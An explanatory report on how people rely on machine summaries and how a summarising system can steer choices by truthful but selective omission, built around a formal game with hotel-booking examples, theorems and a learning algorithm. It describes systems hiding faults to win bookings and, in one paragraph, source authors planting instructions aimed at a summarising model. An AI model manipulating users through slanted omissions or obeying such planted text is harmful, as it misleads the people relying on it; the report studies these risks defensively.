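# Reliance on machine summaries and the risk of manipulation by the system that writes them

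## Why people rely on machine summaries, and what can go wrong

A machine summary is a reduced version of a larger body of material, produced by a computer system so that a person can act without reading all of it. Search engines place a paragraph of generated text above their links, shops condense thousands of reviews into a few lines, and booking sites put a few hotels at the top of a list of hundreds. People rely on these summaries because they don't have time to go through all the material. This is risky because whoever controls a summary can influence the choice that follows, even without stating anything false. *Strategic Representation* (Nair, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) models this problem formally.

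In this report, the source material is the full set of documents, reviews, images or facts that a summary stands for. A representation is any reduced version of that material that a user relies on to make a decision. The summariser is the system that produces the representation, together with whoever sets its aims. The definition includes whoever sets the aims because the company that runs booking software, for example, has a stake in whether anyone books a room, and the software itself does not.

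### Scarce attention

The term "information overload" dates from the early 1960s and means having more information about a question than one can use to decide it. The best-known argument about it came from Herbert Simon, a professor of computer science and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) compared information, which uses up attention, to rabbits, which use up lettuce. He wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so somebody has to ration attention. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) also include his argument that most of the cost of information falls on the people who receive it. Simon told his friends to include the hours they spent reading their newspaper when working out its cost. The answer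 usually alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions.

On this view, a machine that delivers more information can make things worse. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office bought much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the minister and his officials could read what the printers would produce. Simon wanted a condenser, a system that takes in more information than it puts out. According to *Information and Attention*, a later essay on the talk, he thought designers should first ask how much information a system will let them withhold from everyone else.

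Four decades later Lesk (2012), in *One in a Million*, put the reduction that people now routinely need at a million to one. At that ratio nobody can read everything. A person who refuses all summaries still reads a tiny sample, determined by the order in which she happens to come across things. Economists call it "rational inattention" to decide on incomplete information when getting the rest would take more effort than it is worth. Delegating the reading is often an example of this. Nair and colleagues prove, for their model, that taking the summary at face value is the best the reader can do if the summariser really does choose in her interest.

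The other speakers on Simon's panel had reservations that still apply. Martin Shubik, an economist at Yale, denied that full detail protects anybody, because one can easily swindle unwary stockholders by handing them accounts and footnotes they do not understand. More information alone therefore doesn't fix a bad summary. Karl Deutsch, a professor of government at Harvard, argued, in Caulfield's paraphrase, that an organisation needs several overlapping routes for information so that no single bottleneck can eliminate something relevant. Simon knew that some talkers are not on the listener's side. His father had taught him "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", because the flaw in a fast argument tends to turn up the next day. But Simon's condenser was part of the organisation it served, while a traveller on a booking site has no assurance that the system writing the summaries serves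 them.

### From source material to something a person can act on

Summaries, rankings and recommendations discard different things. A summary drops some of the content. A ranking may keep every item, but a reader who stops after the first page never sees the rest. A recommendation can reduce all the source material to one name, or to a yes or no. In practice they are combined, as when a site ranks hotels, shows a few pictures of each, condenses the reviews and puts a badge on one of them. All of these are representations, because the user decides using a reduced version of something but experiences the full version afterward.

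Nair and colleagues use the example of a hotel booking site, which has many photographs of each hotel but can show only a few. The site also has to select which facts to show, because a full description of an item can have hundreds or thousands of attributes, far more than a person can process. These choices affect whether a traveller clicks on the hotel, whether she then books it, and what the site earns.

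Suppose the traveller wants a quiet room with a balcony over the sea. The site has photographs of a balcony, the sea from the roof terrace, the lobby, and the four-lane road under the bedroom windows. It shows her only the first three. All three are genuine, but she wrongly concludes that the room has a balcony over the sea, and she never thinks about a road. The site gains from her booking even if the hotel doesn't suit her, whereas she gains only if it suits her anyway.

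Language models, which power chatbots and generated search summaries, extend this arrangement from hotels to nearly any text. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, describe them as intermediaries between users and sources, and say they affect what users encounter and which perspectives are emphasized or disappear. A few private companies design and run most of these models. A model can also mislead in more ways than a photo gallery, which can only leave pictures out. The model writes new sentences, which can shift the tone of the source or add something the source never contained.

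### Heavy reliance and over-reliance

People can use summaries all day without over-relying on them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of over-reliance, which is adopting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating to the system when one should not. Over-reliance differs from trust because it is something people do rather than feel. A traveller may distrust a booking site and still pick from its first page because she has ten minutes before a meeting. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting advice that was right.

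Reliance on a machine can be judged by whether its advice turned out to be right or wrong. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) call this standard "outcome-graded". Nobody can apply it in advance, and it makes consulting the best doctor in the world a mistake if the treatment fails. If two identical loan applications receive the same machine advice, following it counts as right for the borrower who repays and wrong for the one who defaults. Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, by which a person should accept the machine's advice when she can expect it to do better than her own judgement. If she is right 60 per cent of the time and the machine 99.999 per cent, following its advice is the right choice even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

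Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn a similar idea into a quantity. They look only at cases where the person and the machine disagree, since agreement reveals nothing about who followed whom. The reliance level γ is the probability that the final decision then goes the machine's way:

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

Here a is the final decision, y_AI is the machine's recommendation, and y_H is the judgement the person had formed on her own. The appropriate level of γ is that of a perfectly rational chooser who sees the same case and the same two opinions, and always sides with the one that has the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if her γ is higher than this, and under-relies if it is lower.

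Suppose a traveller and a booking site disagree about 100 hotels, and a rational chooser would side with the site on 70 of them. A traveller who sides with it on 90 relies on it too much. One who sides with it on exactly 70 relies on it the right amount, but may still choose badly by siding with it on the wrong hotels. Guo and colleagues count that loss separately, as a failure to tell good advice from bad. If the site were better, the right number might be 95, so a high level of reliance (γ) does not by itself indicate a problem.

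*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure trust and reliance, counts reliance as appropriate only if the user can tell correct advice from incorrect. By that standard, a user who accepts everything an accurate system suggests is merely complying, however good the results. This standard is hard for readers of summaries to meet, because they could often tell the two apart only by going back to the source material. A more workable definition, which accounts for the effort of checking, is that over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when checking it, or deciding without it, would have served the user better. Under this definition, someone may be right to trust a summary about a restaurant without checking it, but to check one about a surgeon.

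The strategy-graded standard is weak here because it depends on what the user can expect of the machine, and she forms that expectation largely from its past performance. Everything a booking site has told a traveller about hotels can be true, and she may still be unable to tell how often it showed her the facts that mattered.

### How a summary comes to mislead

Suppose forty guests have complained about the nightclub next door to a hotel, and the site's summary of the reviews does not mention noise.

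This may be an accident. Language models drop qualifications, mix up two hotels, or produce claims with no basis in the source. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that fabricated content is hard to detect because it appears in the same fluent and often confident prose as everything else. They cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Over enough hotels, purely accidental errors would make some look better and others worse, without regularly benefiting anyone.

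A summary may also mislead because of a slant that nobody chose. A model that learnt to write about hotels largely from hotels' own text could well end up sounding promotional, and Møller and colleagues note that language models can amplify existing stereotypes and biases. The reviews themselves may also be slanted, if satisfied guests post more often than dissatisfied ones, and even a faithful summary would reproduce that imbalance. Unlike accidental errors, a slant repeatedly distorts summaries in the same direction, whether or not anyone profits.

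The summariser may also have left something out deliberately. A booking site earns money on bookings, and noise puts people off, so its summary of a hotel omits the noise from a nearby nightclub. In strategic representation, the summariser chooses the representation that will lead to the choice it wants, given how the user decides. This differs from an inherited slant, which stays the same when readers change their habits. If travellers start booking only hotels with a bathroom photograph, a strategic site will show them one wherever it can and still leave out the nightclub.

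Selection can be deliberate without anyone meaning to deceive, because someone chose the aim it serves. A company can instruct its software to raise bookings and let it try different displays until bookings rise. The software may then settle on displays that leave out the nightclub, although no employee ever thought about nightclubs.

The traveller cannot tell from one summary whether the system made an accidental error, inherited a slant from its source material, or shaped the summary to serve its own aims. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more capable model should make fewer accidental errors, and better-balanced source material should reduce an inherited slant. Neither helps against a system with its own aims, and greater capability may only make it better at selecting what to include.

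### Who has an interest in the result

The operator, the company that runs the system, is the obvious candidate. In the hotel example, it profits when the traveller books, whether or not she enjoys her stay. But it also wants her to come back, so their interests partly overlap. Nair and colleagues assume that the system does not lie, reasoning that one that intentionally distorts the facts is unlikely to succeed commercially in the long run. This commercial pressure presumably does less to discourage omissions, because customers are less likely to discover them.

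An advertiser who pays the operator wants something more specific than the operator does. A hotel booking site may not care which of two similar hotels a traveller picks, but each hotel cares a great deal, and one may pay for a higher place in the list or a more favourable description. A traveller who fully allows for the site's interest in selling her a room may still not know that this room comes first because of a payment.

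Outsiders who write the source material can also slant a summary, without dealing with the operator at all. A hotel owner, for example, supplies the hotel's description and photographs and can ask friends to post reviews. If he knows that a machine will read this material, he can include phrases he hopes it will repeat in the summary, or even instructions addressed to it. He is not part of the summariser, because he sets none of the system's aims. If he succeeds, he misleads both the traveller and the operator, who may deliver a slanted summary with entirely honest intentions.

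### Why omissions escape notice

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because a false statement gives the reader something to check. If the summary says the hotel has a swimming pool, the traveller can look for it in the photographs or ring the hotel. But she is less likely to ask about noise if the summary doesn't mention it.

An omission doesn't look suspicious, because a short text about a large subject leaves out nearly everything. Nair and colleagues point out that a user given a partial description cannot know which missing attributes the system has withheld and which the item lacks. If a hotel's page shows no gym, the hotel may have no gym or a dirty one.

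Checking an answer also takes far more work when it depends on a whole text than when one sentence can confirm it. Fok and Weld compare two questions that a machine answers by highlighting evidence in a text. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, it highlights the sentence that names Ulm, which is enough if the text comes from a trusted source. Asked whether a film review is positive, it answers yes and highlights praise for the special effects and the theme. The review does contain that praise, but further down the reviewer calls the film terrible. Readers can't discover this from the highlights, because the verdict depends on the sentences around them.

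Fok and Weld also illustrate this with mazes. A path drawn through a maze proves that there is a way out. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, the path to one exit proves very little, and they conjecture that people would need to see the shortest paths to all three. "The best hotel for you" is a similar claim, because true facts about the hotel on the screen cannot establish it without facts about the hotels not shown. To be sure that a summary omits nothing important, the reader would have to go through the source material, which is the work she was trying to avoid.

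Habits of conversation probably make it worse. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people infer things from what a speaker leaves unsaid. If a friend who had stayed at the hotel described it without mentioning noise, the traveller could reasonably assume it was quiet, because a friend would have mentioned the nightclub. A reader who carries this habit over to a machine summary takes an omission as reassurance. Staying at the hotel will not fully correct the traveller's mistake, because she will learn that it is noisy but not that the site already had forty complaints about the noise.

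## A formal model of a system that tells the truth selectively

Nair and colleagues treat the traveller (the user) and the booking site (the system) as two players in a game. The user moves first by choosing a rule for accepting and rejecting items. The system, which knows her rule, then chooses what to show her about each item. It may leave things out but may not make anything up. The results are theorems, and Nair and colleagues tested no people, so the results apply to real travellers and sites only as far as these resemble the players.

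### The moves and the payoffs

An item x is a set of attributes, such as {balcony, sea view, street noise}. Its value to the user is v(x), and the item is worthwhile if v(x) > 0. The label y is 1 if the item is worthwhile and −1 if it is not. Because v applies to the whole set, an item's value can depend on combinations of attributes, as when a traveller cares about a balcony only if it overlooks the sea.

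The game runs as follows.

1. The user has m past items to learn from. She knows all their attributes and whether each was worthwhile.
2. She commits to a choice function h, which assigns "accept" (1) or "reject" (−1) to every display she might see.
3. A new item x turns up at random. The system picks a display z, which may contain only attributes that x really has, and must contain at least k1 and at most k2 of them.
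4. The user sees z, applies h, and accepts or rejects. Whether she was right depends on the whole of x.

Nair and colleagues treat k1 and k2 as facts of the environment, such as the size of a screen or how much a person can take in. Everything the display shows is true of the item, but if k2 is smaller than the number of attributes an item can have, the display can't include them all.

In step 3, the system looks for a display that h accepts. If x contains one of the permitted size, the system shows it:

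φ_h(x) = argmax h(z), over all z ⊆ x with k1 ≤ |z| ≤ k2

Here φ_h(x) is the display that the system chooses for item x, and |z| is the number of attributes in a display. If several displays would lead the user to accept the item, the system can pick any of those, and if none would, it can pick any display, because the choice doesn't change the user's decision.

In their conference slides, Nair and colleagues draw a hotel as nine icons, including a bed, a bowl of noodles, a glass of wine, a sunrise and a beach. The system picks the "most enticing truthful representation" separately for a "foodie" and for a "tourist". It can therefore show the foodie only the hotel's noodles and wine, and the tourist only its sunrise and beach.

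The payoffs are:

User: Pr[h(φ_h(x)) = y]

System: Pr[h(φ_h(x)) = 1]

The user's payoff is the share of items she judges correctly, and the system's payoff is the share she accepts. They agree about every worthwhile item, since both gain when she accepts it. They conflict only over the others. To play well the system has to know her rule, but it does not have to know what she values or how common good items are. (In Bayesian persuasion, a neighbouring model from economics, the informed side moves first and does know what the user values.)

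### Strategic classification in reverse

The game adapts an older one in which people exploit an institution's rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school used the number of books at home to decide whom to admit, parents who knew about the rule could fill an attic with books nobody reads, because books are fairly cheap.

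Hardt and colleagues call the two players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule for sorting cases into "accept" and "reject". Contestant then changes his attributes to get accepted, and each change has a cost. Jury's payoff is the share of cases it classifies correctly, judged by Contestant's original attributes. Contestant's payoff is 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus his costs, so a change that gets him accepted is worth making if it costs less than 2.

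Jury can take advantage of these costs. Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, and families would buy up to 40 books to get a place. If the school demands 140, families with 100 or more will buy enough to qualify, and families with fewer won't. The school gets the pupils it wanted, but some families buy as many as 40 books they have no use for.

Nair and colleagues reverse the roles, so that a person decides by a rule and an institution games it. One side still wants correct decisions and the other still wants acceptances, but the means of gaming are different. Contestant must spend effort or money to change his attributes, whereas the booking site can hide attributes without spending either but cannot add any. The traveller therefore gains nothing by making acceptance take more effort or money, as the school did. She can only require the site to show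 her things that bad hotels cannot truthfully show.

### Why the gaps are not ordinary missing data

Two standard ways to handle missing data are to fill each gap with the average value and to treat "unknown" as its own category. These methods work tolerably when the gaps don't depend on how anyone will treat them, as when a few pages of a survey are lost in the post.

In strategic representation, what the system leaves out depends on how the user interprets omissions. Suppose a traveller assumes average noise whenever a hotel's page doesn't mention it. The site will then mention noise for quiet hotels and omit it for every hotel that is louder than average. If she changes her assumption, the site changes what it leaves out. Treating "unknown" as a third answer does not solve this, because she still cannot tell whether the site withheld an attribute or the hotel lacks it.

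In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how much damage selective withholding can do when applicants do the withholding. They took four sets of credit decisions, from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan, and balanced each so that guessing would be right half the time. They deleted a fifth of all the values at random to imitate innocent gaps, and trained a standard classifier that filled gaps with the average or most common value. Then they simulated applicants who left out whatever hurt their chances.

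| Data set | Accuracy with honest reports | Accuracy with strategic withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80% | 70% |
| Germany | 66% | 52% |
| Poland | 73% | 51% |
| Taiwan | 66% | 50% |

On three of the four data sets, the classifier was about as accurate as a coin toss. An applicant gains by omitting a value whenever the filled-in value looks better than the true one, and with many attributes there is nearly always something worth omitting. When Krishnaswamy and colleagues cut the Australian data to four attributes, the classifier lost only half a percentage point, because the filled-in values happened to count against the applicant. The simulated applicants knew the classifier and always found the best omission, so real applicants would probably do less damage.

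A lender can protect itself by rejecting every incomplete application. This works if no honest applicant has gaps. A traveller can't do the same, because the site doesn't have room to show everything about any hotel, good or bad.

### Three kinds of hotel and one attribute

Nair and colleagues give a small example of how badly a trusting user can do, restated here with hotels. Of every 100 hotels, 5 have a sea view and no street noise, 90 have both a sea view and street noise, and 5 have street noise and no view. Only the first kind is worth booking. The site shows exactly one attribute of each hotel, so k1 = k2 = 1.

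The naive user assumes that the feature on display is the hotel's only feature. A hotel with only a sea view would be good and one with only street noise would be bad, so she accepts "sea view" and rejects "street noise". The site shows "sea view" for all 95 hotels that have one. She books the 5 good ones along with the 90 noisy ones, and correctly turns down the 5 without a sea view. She is right about 10 hotels in 100. Her accuracy would approach zero as the good hotels and those without a sea view became rarer.

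The agnostic user ignores the display and goes by past experience. Most hotels have been bad, so she rejects them all. She misses the 5 good ones and is right about the other 95.

With only two possible displays, there are only four possible rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions per 100 hotels | Bookings per 100 hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept "sea view", reject "street noise" (naive) | 10 | 95 |
| Accept both | 5 | 100 |
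| Accept "street noise", reject "sea view" | 0 | 95 |
| Reject both (agnostic) | 95 | 0 |

A strategic user, who works out the site's response before choosing her rule, would also reject everything. To book a quiet hotel with a sea view, she has to accept the display "sea view", since the site has nothing else to show for that hotel. But the site can show the same thing for the 90 noisy hotels, so accepting it gains her 5 correct decisions and loses her 90. Letting the site show up to two attributes would not help, because it would still show only the view for the noisy hotels.

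The same problem arises in college admissions. American applicants can take either of two standard tests, the SAT and the ACT, or both. Krishnaswamy and colleagues consider a college that would like to accept applicants who took only the ACT and did well. Applicants who did well on the ACT and badly on the SAT can look identical by not reporting their SAT scores, so the college would have to accept them too. In this example, the college does best to reject everyone who reports only a good ACT score, including applicants who honestly took only that test.

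The hotel case is hopeless because the good hotel is good because of something it lacks. If the site could list "quiet" as an attribute, the traveller could accept "quiet" and reject every other display. The site, which gains from every booking, would show "quiet" wherever it truthfully could, and she would be right about all 100 hotels. So the difficulty depends as much on what can go on the list as on how long the list is.

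The score of 95 per cent also overstates how well the agnostic traveller does, because the payoff counts missing a good hotel as no worse than staying in a bad one. She never stays anywhere, so the site earns nothing from her, the 5 good hotels lose a guest, and her rule is no use to someone who needs a room.

### When trust pays, and what experience guarantees

The naive rule is right about only 10 hotels in 100 here because the site choosing what to display is not on the traveller's side. If the site picked an attribute at random, it would display the noise at half of the 90 noisy hotels, and she would be right about 55 hotels in 100. If the site were on her side, it would display the noise at all 90, and she would be right about all 100. In all three cases, she uses the same rule and everything the site displays is true.

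Nair and colleagues call a system benevolent if, whenever it can, it shows a display that leads the user to the correct decision. By their Lemma 3.1, the naive rule is the best one for the user of such a system. This clearly holds in the hotel example, and wherever some truthful display of the right size would lead the user to the right answer. In other cases, the proof supports only the narrower claim that no truthful system could serve a naive user better than a benevolent one does.

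The difference appears when a user values attributes in combination. Suppose a traveller wants a balcony and a sea view together and has no use for either alone. If the site can show only one attribute and she judges the hotel by that alone, she will reject a hotel that has both, even if the site is benevolent. She would do better to treat "balcony" as a signal for the pair, which is how a benevolent site would use it. So even a user with an honest helper can gain from reading a display as a message instead of as the item itself.

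A system can be designed to select information for the user's benefit, so leaving things out does not prove bad intentions. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, study when a system should show supporting information to a person making a decision, given that information is costly and sometimes makes decisions worse. The best policy is to show it only when the expected reduction in the person's errors is above a threshold. On benchmark data sets, this policy did better than always showing the information or never showing it.

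The agnostic user assumes nothing about the system's intentions. She calculates the share of her past items that were worthwhile. If it is clearly above half, she accepts all later items, and if it is clearly below half, she rejects them all. If it is too close to call, she tosses a coin. By Theorem 3.2, her accuracy approaches the larger of μ and 1 − μ, where μ is the true share of worthwhile items. The gap shrinks at the rate 1/√m, where m is the number of past items, so she needs four times as many to halve it. The guarantee holds whatever the system does, because nothing it shows her affects her decision.

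The guarantee is weak for one traveller, though. Formally, it applies only from 197 past cases upward. In the hotel example, it guarantees about 86 per cent accuracy after 400 stays and 93 per cent after 10,000. These are worst-case minimums, and she would usually reach these levels much sooner. If she went with the majority of her first ten stays, she would almost certainly be rejecting everything already, because the chance of five or more of them being good would be under one in 10,000.

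The larger weakness is that the agnostic user's accuracy is capped. If half of all hotels are worthwhile, she is right half the time, however many she has stayed in. She is immune to manipulation because she ignores the display, but she also loses all the information it could have given her. Nair and colleagues therefore present an algorithm that lets a strategic user learn a more discriminating rule.

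### How far the assumptions hold

The model depends mainly on the assumption that the site is truthful. Suppose the site could show anything it liked without penalty. If the traveller's rule accepted even one display, the site would use that display for every hotel. Every rule would then amount to accepting every hotel or rejecting every hotel, and nobody could beat the agnostic user. The traveller can hope to do better only because there are some things the site cannot truthfully show about a bad hotel.

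Nair and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to consumer expectations, legal obligations and business practices. It suits their examples, which include a few attributes of a shop's product, a few frames from a video and a selection of a film's reviews. It fits generated text less well, because a language model can also invent things or change the tone of its source, as well as select from it. The game therefore understates what a dishonest or careless summariser can do.

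The model assumes that the system gains only from acceptances, whereas most businesses also need to keep their customers. A naive traveller in the example would regret 90 of her 95 bookings, and would presumably give up on the site long before then. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that dissatisfied users may leave. A site that misled its customers about one booking in ten might keep them for years. The extreme numbers in the example show what is possible under the model's rules, but a commercial site would probably mislead its customers less often.

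A platform can also use this power for its users' benefit. *Decongestion by Representation* (Nahum, Noti and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Nir Rosenfeld from the 2022 paper, considers holiday homes that too many people want at once. If every listing advertises its sunny balcony, everyone applies for the same few homes and most people get nothing. Showing how quiet each home is instead may spread people out, because they differ more in how much they care about quiet. The platform learns which attributes to show to increase the total value people get from the homes.

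This works out well partly because Nahum and colleagues assume that every attribute adds to an item's value to the user, so hiding one can only make a home look worse than it is. Their model leaves out attributes like street noise, which a site would hide to make a hotel look better. They tested the method on synthetic data and on real ratings with simulated choices. The results show that selective display can help users, but not how often actual platforms use it for that purpose.

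The model also assumes that the user follows a fixed rule and that the system can see it. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, traces this assumption to the Stackelberg game, a standard model in which a leader announces a strategy and a follower responds to it. Most work on strategic classification adopted this format, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still presents it as the common one, with a Contestant who always makes his best response. Podimata considers full knowledge of the rule useful for working out the worst case but far from realistic, because people seldom know exactly how an institution will judge them.

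The assumption is more believable with the roles reversed. An applicant sees one or two of a bank's decisions, whereas a booking site records what millions of travellers click on. The site may know little about any one traveller, but it can group her with others who behave similarly and respond to the rule they seem to share. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by the same four researchers and Itay Eilat, models a responder who has to estimate the rule from examples, but that responder is still the person being judged.

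Keeping the rule secret is a doubtful defence. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions, and a site has access to every decision its users make. Secrecy also wouldn't help the traveller in the hotel example. Even if the site picked attributes at random, without any information about her rule, nine out of ten hotels displaying "sea view" would be noisy, and she should still reject them.

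It is more doubtful that the rule stays fixed. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that users of recommendation systems adapt their behaviour to shape what they will see later, so their choices reflect their beliefs about the algorithm as well as their tastes. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models this with the order of play reversed, so that the platform declares its algorithm and the user then adapts. A user in that model may skip a comedy video she would have enjoyed, because one click could fill her page with comedy. In the worked example, this leaves both her and the platform better off. Strategic representation does not model this mutual adaptation. It best describes habits that change slowly compared with the system's ability to learn them, and Nair and colleagues likewise describe a fast-acting system facing relatively fixed choice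 patterns.

The assumption about past experience is the hardest to defend. The model gives the user a random sample of past items, with all their attributes and their true value to her. A real traveller learns only about hotels she booked, and she booked them because of what the site chose to show her. If she adopts the agnostic rule and rejects everything, she stops learning and would not notice if the hotels improved. Krishnaswamy and colleagues make a similar assumption about honest past data, and name it as the first one later work should relax.

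Hotels are also an easy case, because a guest usually knows by morning whether the street was noisy. A patient who picked a surgeon from a ranked list may never know whether the next surgeon down would have done better. Someone who reads only a one-paragraph summary of a court judgment has no way to label the summary good or bad, so reading a thousand more in the same way would give her no past cases to learn from.

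## How a user can learn to choose well against a selective system

A traveller cannot make a booking site show her everything about a hotel, but she can decide in advance what it must show her before she books. In Nair and colleagues' model, the strategic user, who expects the site to exploit her rule, keeps a list of combinations of k attributes, such as {balcony, sea view} when k is 2. She accepts a hotel if the display includes every attribute in at least one combination, and otherwise rejects it, however attractive the rest of the display looks. She learns the list from hotels where she has already stayed.

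The site has the traveller's list, so it shows a listed combination whenever a hotel has one, and gets the booking. It cannot truthfully do this for a hotel that has none, so having the list doesn't help it there. A good list therefore consists of combinations that good hotels have and bad hotels lack, and the traveller doesn't need to keep it secret.

A user loses very little by using a list instead of some other rule. Nair and colleagues prove that, once the site has responded, any rule leads to the same decisions as some list whose entries fit on the display. Suppose a rule accepts the display {balcony}. The site can then get a booking for every hotel with a balcony. If every hotel has at least two attributes, a list of pairs has the same effect when it includes every pair that contains a balcony.

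### Checking a list against past hotels

By Theorem 4.6, the traveller can find out how well each list would have worked without working out again, for every list she considers, what the site would have shown her for each past hotel. Repeating that work would otherwise seem necessary, because what the site shows her depends on the list.

Nair and colleagues write the rule as a sum of weights:

h(z) = sign( Σ w(z′) ), over all z′ ⊆ z with |z′| ≤ k

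Here z is the display and w(z′) is the weight of a combination z′. Every listed combination has the same positive weight, which is larger than the number of combinations of up to k attributes that any item can contain. Every unlisted combination has the same negative weight, between −1 and 0, so one listed combination outweighs all the unlisted ones together.

Suppose k is 2 and no hotel has more than three attributes. A hotel with three attributes contains six combinations, of which three are single attributes and three are pairs. Let the weight be 7 for a combination on the list and −0.5 for any other. If one pair is on the list, the total is 7 − 5 × 0.5 = 4.5, which is positive. If no combination is on the list, the total is −6 × 0.5 = −3.

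By Theorem 4.6, the traveller can apply the same formula, with the same weights, to the full hotel x:

h(φ_h(x)) = sign( Σ w(z) ), over all z ⊆ x with |z| ≤ k

The left side is the traveller's decision after the site has chosen the display φ_h(x) to suit itself, and the right side doesn't involve the display. The two are equal because a site that can show a listed combination will do so, adding other attributes if the display has a minimum length. So she only has to check whether each past hotel had a listed combination, without simulating the site.

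### The algorithm on four hotels

The algorithm for learning the list has four steps.

1. Choose k, and write down every combination of k attributes that occurs in any past hotel.
2. Strike out every combination that occurs in a bad hotel.
3. Keep the combinations that are left, all of which occur in good hotels.
4. From then on, accept a display only if it contains one of them.

Suppose the possible attributes are a balcony (B), a sea view (S), a pool (P) and a gym (G). The traveller has stayed in four hotels. Those with BSP and BSG were good, and those with BP and SP were bad.

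With k = 1, the algorithm eliminates B and P because of the first bad hotel and S because of the second, leaving only G. The rule "book if there is a gym" correctly classifies BSG and both bad hotels, but it wrongly rejects BSP.

With k = 2, the four hotels contain five different pairs: BS, BP, SP, BG and SG. The algorithm strikes out BP and SP and keeps BS, BG and SG. This list classifies all four hotels correctly. An agnostic user, who considers only the share of good hotels in the past, would have to toss a coin.

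The list may still fail on a new hotel. Suppose a bad hotel has a balcony, a gym and a pool (BGP). The site shows only the balcony and the gym, and the traveller books because BG is on her list. After her stay, she adds BGP to her set of bad hotels and reruns the algorithm, which removes BG from the list and leaves BS and SG.

The algorithm keeps every combination from a good hotel until she sees it in a bad one, which is the only reason BG was on the list. A list containing only BS would have fitted the first four hotels equally well and would have rejected BGP. However, it would also reject any good hotel with a sea view and a gym but no balcony. She cannot tell from her four stays which list is better.

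The difference matters more with realistic descriptions. A hotel with 30 attributes has 435 pairs of attributes. After one good stay and no bad ones, all 435 are on the list, and the site can use any one of them to get another booking. A traveller with little experience might prefer a shorter list, even though this would mean missing some good hotels.

In practice, a traveller would discover only some of her mistakes. Staying at a hotel like BGP would show her that it is bad, but if she used the k = 1 rule, she would keep rejecting hotels like BSP and never find out that she was wrong.

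### When no list fits the traveller's tastes

Theorem 4.7 guarantees that the algorithm makes as few errors as possible on the past hotels, under a condition called realizability. This condition requires that there be some list of combinations of size k such that every good hotel has at least one listed combination and no bad hotel has any.

The traveller can check whether her past hotels are consistent with this. After she strikes out combinations, every good hotel must have at least one left. If a good hotel has none, no list of that size fits all her stays. In the example with k = 1, the hotel BSP has no combination left, so she knows single attributes are not enough.

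If the condition fails, the algorithm can do very badly. Suppose 90 of every 100 hotels have a sea view and no street noise, 5 have both, and 5 have street noise and no view. Only the first kind is good. The algorithm finds a sea view in some bad hotels and strikes it out, so the list is empty and the traveller rejects every hotel. She judges 10 of the 100 correctly. If she had accepted every display of a sea view, she would have judged 95 correctly.

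A single bad stay can break realizability, even if the cause was a broken boiler unrelated to the hotel's listed attributes. Such accidents are common, so realizability is a severe restriction. Nair and colleagues point out that the general problem, without realizability, is hard. Even for ordinary linear classifiers, finding the rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard when no rule is perfect, which means no known method is fast on every large case.

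Krishnaswamy and colleagues, who study applicants withholding information from a lender or a college, have a method that allows for exceptions. It sorts all possible applications into "accept" and "reject" so as to misjudge as few past cases as possible. If an applicant can turn application A into application B by leaving something out, a rule that accepts B must also accept A. Computers can solve this efficiently as a "minimum cut" problem, which means splitting a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight. But the resulting rule can be complicated and fit past cases too closely. A college can also read a whole application, whereas the traveller sees only a few attributes.

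Krishnaswamy and colleagues also find that a rule must be a collection of smaller rules if nobody is to gain by withholding anything. Each smaller rule requires certain features and rejects any application that leaves one of them blank, and an applicant gets in if at least one smaller rule accepts her. The traveller's list has nearly the same form, and there too a blank never counts in anyone's favour.

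### Why a hidden fault never causes a rejection

The largest weakness of the list remains even if the traveller has unlimited experience. It follows from Definition 5.1, which describes the decisions a list can produce on full items:

f(x) = 1 if some z ⊆ x has |z| = ℓ and g(z) = 1; otherwise f(x) = −1

The function g marks the listed combinations, and ℓ is the smallest combination size that can express the decisions. Nair and colleagues call ℓ the "induced complexity".

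Suppose the traveller accepts a hotel x because it contains a listed combination z. Any hotel x′ with all the attributes of x and some more also contains z, so she accepts x′ too. For example, she cannot accept {balcony, sea view} and reject {balcony, sea view, street noise}. A fault that the site can leave out of the display can therefore never cause a rejection.

This applies to any rule, not only to lists, because any display that gets the quiet hotel accepted also truthfully describes the noisy one. More stays won't help, because if she books a noisy hotel and then strikes {balcony, sea view} off her list, she rejects the quiet hotels along with the noisy ones.

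Weighing good points against bad ones doesn't help either. Suppose the traveller gives a balcony 2 points and street noise −5, and books if the total is positive. A hotel with both should score −3, but if the site can show a single attribute, it will show the balcony and the hotel will score 2. By Lemma 5.8, every scoring rule under which a combination never scores more than the sum of its parts' scores is equivalent to a list with entries of size k1, the smallest number of attributes the site may show. If k1 is 1, the traveller books any hotel with at least one good point.

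Raising k1, the minimum number of attributes the site must show, gives such a traveller some protection. If a hotel has only a balcony and street noise, and the site must show two attributes, it has to show the noise. But if the hotel also has a gym, the site can show the balcony and the gym. The minimum makes no difference to a strategic user with a list, because she never relied on the site running out of good things to show.

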